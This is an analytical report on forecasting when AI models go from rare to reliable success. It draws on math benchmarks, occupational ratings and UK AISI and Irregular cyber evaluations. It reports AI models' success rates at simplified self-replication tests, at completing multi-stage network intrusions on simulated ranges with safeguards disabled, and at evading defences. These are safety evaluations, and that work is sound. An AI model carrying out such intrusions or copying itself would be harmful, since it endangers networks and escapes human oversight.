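If every problem had had the same 29 percent success rate, eight runs would have solved 94 percent of them. But Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would solve less than 50 percent of the problems however many times it ran. To check this, it drew ten unsolved problems at random and gave the model 100 more attempts at each, all of which failed. A problem with a 3 percent success rate would have had less than a 2 percent chance of remaining unsolved after all 132 attempts, so the model's success rate on these ten was probably well below 3 percent.

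Epoch AI then added 95 runs of other models, including 16 by ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57 percent, at least once. The models mostly succeeded on the same problems. Epoch AI sorted the runs into six groups, mostly by model, and 140 of the 165 problems had been solved in at least two groups. GPT-5's 32 runs contributed only one problem that no other group had solved. ChatGPT Agent contributed 14, probably because some problems depend on obscure results that a search can find.

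Epoch AI guessed that repeating all these runs would solve at most 70 percent. It also said in advance that a future model's gains on the 57 percent would mean models had become more reliable, while gains on the rest would mean they had learned to do something new.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 percent in a single run in March 2026. Some model had already solved 57 percent of the problems, so greater reliability on those problems could explain the whole score. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 Pro roughly matched the score GPT-5 was expected to reach with unlimited attempts. This fits the near-term claim well, although the Pro version also uses more computation.

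Fable 5's 87 percent in June is much harder to interpret. If the test had not changed, at least 30 of its points would have come from problems that no model had solved by October, and at least 17 from problems that Epoch AI thought were out of reach. But the review in May flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If nobody could get credit for a flawed problem, only about 193 of the 290 were solvable, and models had already solved 165 of those, or 85 percent. Fable 5 could then have reached its score by reliably solving problems that earlier models had solved only rarely, plus repaired problems that were never very hard. Some models may have matched a wrong official answer, so the truth lies somewhere between these two readings.

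Tier 4 has the same ambiguity. By March, all runs by all models had solved only 20 of its 48 problems. Fable 5 then scored 88 percent on the roughly 41 remaining private problems, or about 36 solved, so at least 16 of them had never been solved before. Many problems may have gone from no successes to success in three months with no rare success recorded in between, but corrections to a third of the 48 problems would also affect 16, so the corrections alone could explain the change. Epoch AI could settle this by comparing runs only on the problems it did not change.

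A smaller comparison, of two GPT-5 Pro runs on Tier 4, is cleaner. The model solved six problems in a web app and six on Epoch AI's usual scaffold, and four of them were the same. On the even test described earlier, where every item has the same low success rate, it would usually have repeated none or one. GPT-5 Pro could therefore already solve several Tier 4 problems almost reliably while its overall score was low.

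GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 38 percent of Tier 4 at least once in ten runs (pass@10), the same share that GPT-5.4 Pro solved in one run. One of those ten runs solved a problem that no model had solved before. GPT-5.5 then scored about 75 percent, roughly twice as much, though on the corrected problems. Treating GPT-5.4's pass@10 as a ceiling for its successor would have produced a badly wrong forecast.

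### One difficulty scale for 497 agents

Epoch AI's pool covers one benchmark. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, assembled results from 17 agent benchmarks in areas such as programming, web browsing and cybersecurity. Their main dataset covers 5,230 tasks and 497 agent configurations, each a model combined with a scaffold. They fitted a simpler version of the item response model that Liu and colleagues used, with one number for each agent's ability and one for each task's difficulty:

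log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

This model's AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.937. Random guessing would score 0.5. The AUC fell to 0.715 when all tasks were given the same difficulty, and to 0.806 when each task was given the average difficulty of its benchmark. Differences in difficulty between individual tasks therefore matter a great deal, and they are largely the same for different agents.

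This indirectly supports persistence for individual items. If one scale describes all tasks, an item that a model solves 5 percent of the time lies 2.9 units above the model's ability, and later models will solve it reliably once ability has risen by 4.3 units. An item that the first model solves one time in 10,000 would need a rise of 10.6 units. A rare success therefore suggests that an item will be among the next to be solved reliably, but how soon depends on how fast ability grows.

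The dataset does not test whether rare successes predict reliable competence soon after. It averages only 1.2 attempts per agent-task pair, so a recorded success could be a lucky run or a dependable skill. Krsteski and Meyer also measured the fit on the same results they used to estimate the abilities and difficulties, and they did not follow one model to its successor. But they have published the results, so a researcher could add release dates and repeat the runs on items near the threshold.

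They also tried to predict a task's difficulty without running any agent, using the task's text and signs of uncertainty in language models that read it. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with actual difficulty, and only 0.23 on a benchmark that the predictor had not seen. A task's description is therefore weak evidence of how far away success is when no model has solved the task.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared successive models task by task, but their two-success rule excludes most single successes. Neither that study nor Epoch AI's can show how often a task solved once in twenty attempts was later solved four times in five.

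### Thousands of ratings by workers

Benchmarks with a fixed answer key cover a narrow sample of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked people with experience of a job to judge AI answers to tasks from that job. The tasks came from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks, filtered by GPT-4 to those where a language model might save at least 10 percent of the time. GPT-5 wrote concrete examples of these tasks. Five of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered each example, and the raters did not know that the answers came from AI.

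Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept it without edits. After quality checks, the study had about 60,000 ratings of answers to about 12,000 examples. Models scored 7 or more on 60 percent of answers, but only 27 percent got a 9, which meant the answer was better than an average worker would produce.

Mertens and colleagues asked which of two patterns describes AI progress. In a "crashing wave", success falls steeply as tasks get longer, so each better model goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding on a narrow band of tasks. In a "rising tide", success varies little with task length, and each better model improves slightly on tasks of every length.

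In a crashing wave, a task spends little time at a 5 percent success rate, so a rare success does predict reliable competence soon after. But taking a lack of successes as reassurance is dangerous, because a tester may miss the 5 percent stage altogether. In a rising tide, a task can stay at 5 percent for years. A rare success is then weak evidence about the next release, and a tester who sees no successes has more time.

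Their data fit the rising tide pattern. When tasks took people ten times as long, the success rate fell from 60 to about 53 percent. With the steeper slope they calculated from the data of Kwa and colleagues, it would have fallen to about 34 percent. Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

Progress was steady and fairly slow on tasks that take people an hour and a half. The best models' success rate rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025, which multiplies the odds of success by about 1.56 in 15 months. At this pace, a task that started at 5 percent would take around twelve years to reach 80 percent. By contrast, scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 6 to 88 percent in eleven months.

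The study includes hardly any tasks with success rates near zero, so it cannot show how performance on such tasks changes. Its fitted success rates mostly lie between 44 and 67 percent. It does show that progress from there to reliable success can take a long time. Throughout the period studied, the best models could reach an 80 percent success rate only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

Mertens and colleagues also report that the length of task models can handle doubles every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's estimates. They warn against relying on this figure because, when the curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat, a tiny rise in success rates corresponds to a huge increase in task length. They prefer to measure progress by success rates.

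If the trend continues, the best models will complete most of these tasks acceptably 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030, and outperform an average worker 78 to 91 percent of the time. Mertens and colleagues consider these figures an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. They think near-perfect results at the level of an average worker could take until 2035.

The method may partly explain the flat curve. Every task, including all the necessary information, had to fit into about 150 words. Answers were limited to 700 words, and the models had no files to edit and nobody to ask. Engineering tasks in the sample took people 21 hours on average, and a 700-word answer is unlikely to replace that much work. Shortening a long task to fit this format may remove most of the steps at which a model would fail.

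Mertens and colleagues tested other explanations for the steep slope in METR's data. Removing the shortest tasks hardly changed it. Mistaken time estimates could explain it only if the typical estimate were wrong by a factor of 5.5. They think the kind of task matters more. METR's software tasks have one correct result, which a single mistake can ruin, whereas a manager may accept many different versions of a memo. If so, success should go from rare to reliable most quickly on tasks where everything has to be right, such as those in the table of benchmarks.

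### Why the table makes progress look faster

The makers of the tests in that table wanted tasks that current models fail, people can pass and a computer can grade, so the tests are not a random sample of hard tasks.

Choosing questions that a model fails is enough to produce a low starting score, so some of the early rise on such a test would happen even if models did not improve. Suppose a test maker writes questions on which a model's success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, lets the model try each once, and keeps only the ones it fails. The model starts with a score of zero on those questions but would score 33 percent on a second try. If the test maker kept only questions that the model failed four times in a row, the model would still score about 17 percent on the next try.

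Requiring a known answer also ensures that somebody can do the task. Epoch AI describes the usual benchmark format as text-only questions with easily graded answers that experts can find in several hours. It considers this format obsolete because models have mastered so many such tests. Its main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A METR employee writes in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* that GPQA was extremely challenging in early 2024 and close to saturation barely a year later.

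Tests that omit part of the recipe can be harder for models. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA product, gave models the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models got about 40 percent right. Laboratory work meets almost none of the recipe's conditions, so its lead time is probably longer than those seen in mathematics and programming tests.

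Tests that are easy to grade are also easy to train on, because reinforcement learning needs an automatic way to recognise success. Developers can benefit from this without training on the test itself, by writing thousands of similar tasks. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* therefore calls benchmarks "substantially endogenous to the models". It argues that METR's time horizons and an index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, which both sped up in 2024, may share a distortion and so should not count as independent confirmation.

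FrontierMath allows a partial check for training on test problems, because OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and Epoch AI keeps the others private. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those 28 and 55 percent of the private ones. On Tiers 1–3, it solved 52 percent of the problems OpenAI had access to and 42 percent of the private ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. The results give no sign that OpenAI trained on the accessible problems, though they can't rule out training on similar ones.

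The earliest successes on a test may also come from its easiest items. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, another forum post, suggests that the FrontierMath problems models solved first turned out to need few ideas. A later rise from 30 to 60 percent could then come from much better reasoning or only from solving more of the simple problems, and outsiders can't tell which because they can't see the problems. The one Tier 4 problem that GPT-5.4 Pro was first to solve seems to have been easier than intended. The model appears to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

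Tests also disappear from the record. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) defines saturation as the point at which the top models can no longer be told apart, and studies which design choices bring it on sooner. Saturated tests leave a score history, but researchers may abandon a test on which models make no progress long before anyone could measure a lead time. If ten of thirty hard tests reached 80 percent within two years and researchers stopped reporting the other twenty, the remaining histories would suggest that models reach 80 percent on every hard test within two years.

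Developers' own reports have similar gaps. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) examined three families of models and found that developers report different benchmarks from one model to the next within the same family, partly because older tests saturate and harder versions replace them. Scores on a new version start low again, and developers stop reporting results on the items the previous model sometimes solved, just when a forecaster would want to follow them.

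The remedy is to pick tests before anyone knows the results. Two recent ones are suitable. In Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 problems (3 percent) with a budget of $300 per problem. All 68 were open questions in mathematics in August 2026, so there was no guarantee, as there usually is with a test, that they could be solved.

The other is *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a November test of 69 long programming tasks in which an agent has to keep building on its own code and pass every step. Each model made four runs per task. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded on 10.1 percent of its runs and solved 19 tasks at least once, averaging about 1.5 successes in four runs on those tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 17 tasks, but succeeded on nearly three-quarters of its runs at them. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model. If the next Gemini flagship solved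 Argon's 19 tasks on every run and no others, the near-term claim would have held for each of those tasks, but the model would still score only 27.5 percent.

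## Cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute and others

Cyber testers often run each new model on the same private tasks and publish the number of attempts and the budget, so their results can show whether rare success came before reliable success. Narrow tasks each test one skill, and testers have dozens of them, enough to calculate average success rates. Cyber ranges take many hours to attack and testers have only a few, so a model's record on each one is usually about ten attempts.

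### Two years of averages

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers more than 30 models the institute had tested since November 2023, usually with ten attempts per task. In early 2024 the best models completed just over 10 percent of apprentice-level cyber tasks, which suit someone with less than a year of experience. By late 2025 they completed about half. Success rates on simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself onto other computers, rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. AISI had not seen any model try to copy itself spontaneously.

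If the log-odds rose steadily at the same pace, going from 5 to 80 percent would take a little over three years for the apprentice-level tasks and about two and a half years for self-replication. Both figures are averages over many tasks, so success on single tasks may have gone from rare to reliable much faster. AISI's charts also show the best result any model had achieved by each date, so the line doesn't fall when a newer model does worse, and a lucky score stays on it until another model beats it.

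Models improved much faster on expert-level tasks, which normally require more than ten years of experience. According to AISI, no model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of attempts, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. In a later comparison, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Neither reached 80 percent, but both came close within about a year of the first success by any model.

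A model first completed an expert-level task in a year when the best models still failed half of the apprentice-level tasks. The years of experience a person needs for a task are therefore a poor guide to what models will learn next. Testers who waited for models to master the easier tasks before trying the harder ones would have missed the first successes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model moved the new estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0. On METR's curve, with β equal to 1, going from 5 to 80 percent success takes 6.2 doublings. A forecaster would therefore have predicted a lead time of just over four years in November and about two and a half years in February, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either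 trend. Some of the gap between these forecasts and the expert-level record comes from the token budget, because AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per attempt when it measures time horizons.

The suite can no longer show where the best models become unreliable, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 rarely fail even its longest tasks. Only six of the tasks take people eight hours or more. AISI had timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, so some of the long tasks may also take people less time than estimated. AISI had to use its cyber ranges to find tasks on which these models sometimes fail.

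### The Last Ones

The Last Ones has 32 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues group into nine milestones. It is easier to attack than a well-run company because the model starts with access to the network, no person or software defends the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI let the models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
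| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later reported as 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5, first report | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
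| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Six models older than Mythos Preview had 40 full-budget runs in total, ten each for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and five each for the other four. No run completed the task. If each run had had a 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one completion would have been 87 percent. AISI also ran two still older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but gave them only 10 million tokens, so their failures are weak evidence of what they could have done with more.

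A tester who looked only at completions would have had no warning before April. The number of completed steps did give one. AISI reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 of the 32 steps, and that Mythos Preview averaged 22. A simple calculation shows how much the first of those figures could have told a forecaster. Suppose that a model passes each step with the same probability q and that a run ends at its first failure. Then

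average steps completed = q + q² + … + q³²

chance of finishing = q³²

An average of 16 steps corresponds to a chance of passing each step (q) of about 95.3 percent and a 22 percent chance of finishing. An average of 22 steps corresponds to a q of 97.6 percent and a 46 percent chance of finishing. The chance of failing a step roughly halved between the two models, from 4.7 to 2.4 percent. Halving it again would raise the chance of finishing to 68 percent, and another halving would raise it to 83 percent. The newer checkpoint finished 6 of 10 attempts, which is close to 68 percent.

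Both models finished less often than this calculation predicts. It gives Opus 4.6 only a 9 percent chance of failing all ten runs. One explanation is that some steps around the middle of the chain are much harder than the rest. The results for Mythos Preview also fit this explanation. Its three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in ten attempts, so the other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, little more than Opus 4.6 managed. Mythos Preview seems to have improved mainly by getting past an obstacle in some runs and then finishing. But AISI found that the model was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so some of those seven runs may have needed only more tokens.

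The average number of steps completed was a better forecasting tool than the count of full completions. The average had reached half of the chain about two months before any model finished, so a safety team could reasonably have expected the next flagship model to finish some of the time. The team could not have known this from the average alone, because a model that always gets stuck halfway would produce the same average.

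The results for OpenAI's models come closest here to testing the near-term claim. GPT-5.4 finished none of its ten runs. GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch, and 3 of 10 in AISI's later post, which does not explain the difference. That one run determines whether the model falls within the 1 to 20 percent range for rare success. GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, came close to completing the whole simulation in July, The Decoder reported. If most of its runs finished, the ability went from rare to nearly reliable in one release. But a model could average close to the full 32 steps while often stopping just short of the end, so the average does not show how many runs finished.

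### Cooling Tower

The Cooling Tower range simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview could not complete it, but warned that this didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The model had got stuck in the ordinary office-style part of the network, before it needed most of the skills the range was meant to test.

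By May a newer checkpoint of the same model had finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. The change took about a month and came without a new release or name. Testers recorded no model that succeeded on only 1 or 2 attempts in 10. If the April test also had ten attempts, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. But the newer checkpoint also did better on The Last Ones, and together the results make some real improvement likely.

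Cooling Tower shows that a result of zero can be misleading when a task has several parts. Mythos Preview's weakness in April was in skills that it was already using, with partial success, on The Last Ones. Its zero could have been misread as a lack of industrial skills that would take a long time to acquire. Testers could have found this out in April by starting some runs just after the office network. If the model had finished those runs, they would have known that the office network was the only remaining obstacle.

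### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy with the US security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed its design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI. Therefore, no model could have learned a published solution. AISI told the models to take control of an administrator account in the company's research network and gave them no hints. It switched off their cyber safeguards and the internet connection.

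Both Astra models succeeded every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra was much faster. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solution. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Success rates can't reflect such gains once they reach 100 percent, and they may also fail to reflect progress while they are stuck at zero. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports AISI's view that GPT-5.6 Sol might solve the range with more time, more computing power or a different setup.

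This suggests the jump could have happened without any sudden new skill. Suppose GPT-6 Astra is faster than GPT-5.6 Sol by the same factor that GPT-6.2 Astra is faster than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol's median solution would then take about 118 hours and cost about $1,100. If AISI stopped runs well before that, GPT-5.6 Sol would fail nearly always, while a model two or three times as fast would nearly always succeed. Any test with a fixed limit can show a jump in success when speed improves steadily.

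AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments to check them and build their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. If GPT-5.6 Sol could not do this at all, more time would not have helped it. A few long runs of the older model would help decide between the two explanations.

Help Net Security, Infobae and Mathur all report that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, without saying how many runs it had or how far it got. If it had twelve runs, like the newer models, twelve failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 26 percent. A model that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts has a 54 percent chance of failing twelve times in a row. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have been at the stage of rare success without anyone noticing. Partial progress is also harder to score on this range, because a network without a planted route has no agreed list of steps.

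#### The unintended starting position

A misconfigured router in the range let the models reach protected internal servers from their starting machine, though without any passwords. Mathur reports that AISI describes this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise". If AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version of the range, the mistake would have helped that model too, so it cannot explain why one model always failed and the next always succeeded.

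The mistake does affect how hard a task the Astra models completed, because it let them skip the intended first step of breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. If that step is the hardest, an Astra model that starts where AISI intended might succeed only occasionally. Mathur reports that the next version of the range will have one starting position outside the network and one inside. Comparing results from the two will show how much the mistake helped the models.

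Other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The range's machines had automated protection, but no security team watched for intruders. A standard Windows password protection was off because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 on. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the results "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also said that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

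#### Could the range have shown a rare success?

A range can reveal a stage of rare success only if testers run it on a model in that stage. By the time Zero Energy was ready, GPT-6 Astra could already solve it every time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the only weaker model in the published results. The range therefore came too late to give early warning of GPT-6 Astra's ability, even if models do pass through a stage of rare success on it. Infobae reports that AISI expects the problem to continue, because at the present pace models may overtake new ranges before AISI finishes developing them.

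AISI can still find out whether there was a stage of rare success. It plans to test models from other developers on Zero Energy, and some of these may fall between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in ability. OpenAI may also have saved checkpoints from the roughly two months between those two releases. Both checkpoints of Mythos Preview had middling results on The Last Ones, so a middling result on Zero Energy would not be surprising. It would show that the jump was partly a product of testing only a few finished models. If each checkpoint either always failed or always succeeded, there really was no stage of rare success, and waiting for one would be a poor safety policy for this kind of task.

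### FrontierCyber

FrontierCyber, the company Irregular's test on real software and hardware, is broader than any cyber range. In September 2026, Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same 226 challenges. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was about the same on challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easy, medium and hard, while GPT-6 Astra's varied across those levels.

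| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by | Releases from 5.6 Sol to 80 percent at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 10.5 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | – | – |

The last column assumes that every release multiplies the odds by the same factor, and two scores are weak evidence for that. Still, it shows that three nearly identical starting rates could be followed by very different waits for reliable competence. On the easy challenges, the near-term claim looks likely to hold. On the medium and hard ones, reliable competence would take three or four releases. If releases kept coming two months apart, four would take only about eight months.

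A forecaster with only GPT-5.6 Sol's results could not have told the tiers apart by their success rates. The tiers most likely improved by different amounts because their similar success rates came from different mixes of challenges. Many easy challenges may have been just out of the older model's reach, while most of the medium ones it failed may have been far beyond it. Repeated attempts at each challenge could have shown this in advance. Irregular's difficulty labels helped somewhat, since the easy tier improved most, but the hard tier improved more than the medium one.

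The zeros on the elite tier are weak evidence. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, GPT-5.6 Sol's 34 successes at a rate of no more than 17 percent imply about 195 challenges outside the elite tier, leaving only about 30 in it. A model that could solve 10 percent of elite challenges would have about a 4 percent chance of solving none of 30, and a greater chance if the tier is smaller. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, and AISI later watched the same model take over Zero Energy, a network that AISI had hardened. Zero Energy lacked some of the protections of a fully hardened system, so the two findings are compatible, but they show how much a reassuring result depends on the choice of target.

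The same model's score also varies with the challenges included. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or just under 10 percent, on an earlier version of FrontierCyber. The model solved 15 percent on the September version. Comparing its earlier score with the newer model's score on the September version would overstate the gain.

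### Scenarios and single skills

Irregular's CyScenarioBench is a better test of whether occasional successes become more frequent, because each scenario is a long attack with several stages and Irregular reports average success rates over repeated attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 27 percent of attempts and GPT-6 Astra on 59 percent. GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, and earlier OpenAI models had already solved eight of those. The ninth can account for at most 10 of the 32 percentage points gained, so at least 22 came from the other eight. On the nine scenarios it solved, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on about two thirds of its attempts.

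This is good evidence that earlier successes predicted where the next model would improve. It doesn't show reliable competence, which would require success on four attempts in five. Irregular also doesn't report the older model's success rate on each scenario, so we can't tell whether the gains came from scenarios the older model solved once in twenty attempts or half the time.

Irregular's third suite, the Atomic Challenges, tests shorter tasks in three areas. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt at network attacks and at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, up from 94 and 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In evasion, which means avoiding a target's defences, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 52 percent of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol on 51. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the suite's 22 challenges at least once, and both unsolved challenges must be in evasion because it never failed in the other two areas.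 Although GPT-6 Astra more than doubled the score on FrontierCyber, it was hardly better at evasion. AISI's ranges could not have shown this because they have no security team to evade.

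## Tasks on which occasional success did not become reliable

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both evaded defences on about half of their attempts, so one release brought almost no gain. This falls short of a counterexample to the near-term claim, which requires a task that a model completes on roughly 1 to 20 percent of attempts and that models two releases later still often fail. Sceptics have proposed several such tasks.

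| Task | Early result | Later result | Time and releases between | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised planning puzzles | 4.3%, GPT-4, 2023 | 52.8%, o1-preview, autumn 2024 | About 18 months, 3 releases | Slow, then a jump |
| Freelance projects | 2.5%, October 2025 | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5, mid-2026 | Under 8 months, at least 4 Anthropic releases | Slow, still rising |
| Driving | Six cars finish a race through a mock city, 2007 | Driverless taxis open to the public, 2020 | 13 years | Slow |
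| OpenAI's own research tasks | 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes, January 2026 | About 15 minutes, July 2026 | 6 months, at least 2 releases | Flat on one reading |
| Open Erdős problems | 3%, September 2026 | No comparable retest | – | Unknown |

Progress was slow in three of these cases and flat for half a year in a fourth, and the fifth is too recent to judge. None has clearly stalled for good, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody can prove that a stall is permanent and stalled tests tend to drop out of the record. For a sixth case, long multiplication, there is a mathematical proof of failure.

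### Long multiplication

To multiply two long numbers by hand, a person multiplies the first number by each digit of the second, then shifts and adds these partial products. *Faith and Fate* (2023) considers a language model that uses this method without a calculator, always adds correctly, and gets each partial product wrong with a fixed probability ε. The paper proves that, however small ε is, the chance of a wrong final answer approaches 100 percent as the second number gets longer. Two mistakes could cancel out, but the upper bound on the chance of that shrinks tenfold with each extra digit. If mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct answer is roughly (1 − ε)ⁿ, where n is the number of digits in the second number, just as exact-match scores shrink with the length of an answer. With an error rate of 1 percent, the model succeeds 95 percent of the time when n is 5, 37 percent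 when n is 100, and 5 percent when n is 300.

The proof does not show that a model will always fail at any particular length. A successor that cut its error rate about thirteenfold, to 0.07 percent, would get 300-digit multipliers right 80 percent of the time. The proof also assumes that the error rate never falls, so it does not cover a model that checks its work or runs a program. Whether multiplication is a counterexample depends on how the task is defined. Models could become reliable at a fixed length, but a tester who lengthens the numbers after every release will always find models that succeed only rarely.

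Weak arithmetic did not prevent progress in harder mathematics either. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. Three years later, OpenAI reported that a model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics.

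### Planning puzzles in disguise

Blocksworld is a classic planning puzzle in which the solver lists the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. *PlanBench* (2022) includes disguised versions that keep the logic but replace the names of the moves and conditions with misleading words or random strings. GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 puzzles (4.3 percent) with misleading words and 12 (2 percent) with random strings. An older model, InstructGPT-3, had solved 14 and 6. The researchers concluded that GPT-4's success on ordinary Blocksworld probably came from matching familiar patterns, since changing the names should not affect real reasoning.

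For the next year and a half, rare successes on the disguised puzzles did not become reliable. According to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the best ordinary language model solved 62.6 percent of the plain puzzles, but ordinary models still solved only a few percent of the disguised ones. Then OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its models that it trained to reason at length before answering. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the plain puzzles, 52.8 percent of those with misleading words and 37.3 percent of a randomised set on which earlier models had scored zero. GPT-4's rare successes did not indicate when this improvement would come, because it resulted from a change in how OpenAI trained its models.

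Even o1-preview lost 45 percentage points when only the names in the puzzles changed. With one worked example in the prompt, it solved 247 of the 600 disguised puzzles (41 percent) and took 82 seconds on average. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each. These scores are two years old, and current models probably do much better, since models have gone from 3 to 95 percent on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. But o1-preview's 52.8 percent was still short of reliable competence, and it took three releases to reach that score.

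### Freelance projects from start to finish

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests whether AI agents can do paid freelance work in 23 fields, including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Each of its 240 projects comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. People compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours.

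When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, or six of them. Among Anthropic's later models, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.75 percent, Opus 4.6 scored 4.17, Opus 4.8 scored 8.33 and Fable 5 scored 15.8. OpenAI's models went from 1.67 percent for GPT-5 to 2.5 for GPT-5.2 and 6.25 for GPT-5.5. Two releases after Opus 4.5, Anthropic's models were still far from reliable on these projects.

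Progress was still fast when measured in months. The odds of success rose about sevenfold in under eight months, and the same pace would bring the score to 80 percent around the middle of 2027. Measured in releases, the odds doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 and doubled again with Fable 5, so reaching 80 percent at that rate would take a little over four more releases. Some of this gain came from a better test setup. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the newer models ran in stronger scaffolds, with a second agent that criticised each piece of work until it approved the result. The budget also rose from at most $30 per project to $50, and then to $150 for Fable 5. These were one-off improvements, so the pace may not last.

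Even an 80 percent score would not show that AI could do a whole freelance job. As Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. The index leaves out work that requires talking to the client.

### Driving and the march of nines

In 2007 six driverless vehicles finished DARPA's Urban Challenge, a 60-mile race through mock city traffic. Waymo did not open a driverless taxi service to the public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. Andrej Karpathy, who once led Tesla's work on self-driving software, calls the slow stretch between a working demonstration and a dependable product the "march of nines". He says each additional nine of reliability, from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent, takes about the same amount of work.

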